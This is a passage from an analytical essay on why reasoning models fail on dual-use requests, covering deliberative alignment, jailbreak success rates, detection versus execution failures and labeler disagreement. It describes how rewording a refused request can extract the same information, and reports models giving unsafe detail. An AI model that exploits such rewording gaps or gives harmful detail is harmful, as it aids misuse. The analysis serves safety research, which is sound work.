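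The evidence for this is a handful of examples, with no failure rate. They show that a model can mention a concern and still give a harmful answer, but not how often mentioning one helps. A researcher could measure that by removing the concern from the trace, or adding one where there was none, and checking whether the answer changes. Mentioning safety in passing is also much less than weighing the reasons on each side.

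Millière says that R1 learned to reason from worked examples and from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Its failures could therefore reflect a lack of training in how to reason about harmful requests. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which it used for o1 and o3, provides training of this kind. Yuan and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The developer adds the relevant safety policy to a prompt and tells a reasoning model to consult it before answering.
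2. A second model, which also has the policy, discards examples with unsafe answers.
3. The developer trains the final model on the remaining reasoning and answers, but removes the policy from the prompts, so that the model has to learn to recall and apply it.
4. Reinforcement learning then improves the model's use of the policy.

Millière considers this promising because the model learns to reason about norms instead of only imitating approved responses. His figures for o1 are mixed. On StrongReject, a set of jailbreak tests, o1 did better than GPT-4o against the most effective attacks but still failed 28% of the time. On a public platform where people compete to break models, attacks succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o.

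The two requests that Yuan and colleagues sent to o3 suggest one way this training can fail. In the published parts of its reasoning, o3 treated the neutral request as a technical calculation and didn't mention the policy. For the more malicious request, it consulted the policy and concluded that it had to refuse. The model could apply its rules, but in this pair it seems to have done so only when the wording sounded dangerous. This supports the reductionist's reply that developers can train a model to weigh norms, and that this ability can fail to generalize.

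Uppaal and colleagues tried to separate failures to notice a risk from failures to act on it. They took dual-use prompts to which a model had responded unsafely, showed it each prompt again without the response, and asked whether it should answer freely, answer with limits or refuse. If the model chose to answer freely, they counted the original response as a failure of detection. If it chose either of the other options, they counted it as a failure of execution. Both were common. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had trained to give safe completions, more often failed in execution. It labeled prompts as needing limits after giving unsafe detail in its normal answers to them.

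This resembles Millière's observation about R1, except that Uppaal and colleagues didn't examine the reasoning behind the original answers. Their follow-up question also draws attention to safety, so a model may detect a risk when asked how it should respond that it missed when answering the original request. Some apparent failures of execution could therefore have been failures to detect the risk when the model first answered.

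Their overall scores give no clear sign that general reasoning ability solves the problem. On a measure that counts helpfulness only when a response is safe, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.41 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.44. Two Qwen3 models and a small model trained on R1's outputs had the three lowest scores, between 0.23 and 0.26. Uppaal and colleagues limited all three to 1,000 tokens, which may have cut them off while they were still reasoning, so these scores don't show that reasoning makes models worse.

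### Whether these conflicts count against the thesis

Many dual-use cases aren't jailbreaks, because a jailbreak gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. If trainers decided that a borderline request should be answered, a model that answers it is behaving as they intended, even if some users misuse the answer. The same reasoning applies when a student and a criminal send identical words, since a model that gives the response the developer chose for both hasn't been jailbroken.

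The reply works less well for requests like the pair that Yuan and colleagues sent to o3. Training based on intent could allow o3 to give information in response to one wording but not another. An attacker who changed the wording would then get information that o3 had refused to give, using a prompt that its trainers may have wanted it to answer. Whether this is a jailbreak depends on whether the trainers meant to forbid the request or the information. Safe-completion training settles this by judging the response, so information that is too dangerous for one wording is too dangerous for the other. Some answers that the old training permitted therefore became failures under the new training, even though the prompts were the same.

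Sometimes trainers haven't agreed on what they want. When Uppaal and colleagues had annotators rate the harmfulness of responses from 0 to 3, each annotator differed from the others by an average of 0.56 points on dual-use prompts and 0.27 on harmless ones. If labelers are evenly split between a refusal and a harmful answer, a reward model fitted to their choices will give both the same score. By the log-odds equation given earlier, the trained model's odds of complying will then equal the reference model's. Safety training could therefore include thousands of examples covering the prompt and still leave the model as likely to comply as before.

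A reductionist can fairly call this a fault in the specification, since the labels never marked refusal as the correct response. If so, the resulting answer may not be a jailbreak. But the fault isn't a gap in data coverage, because the prompts were already in the training data. To fix it, the developer has to decide what the model should do and relabel the existing examples.
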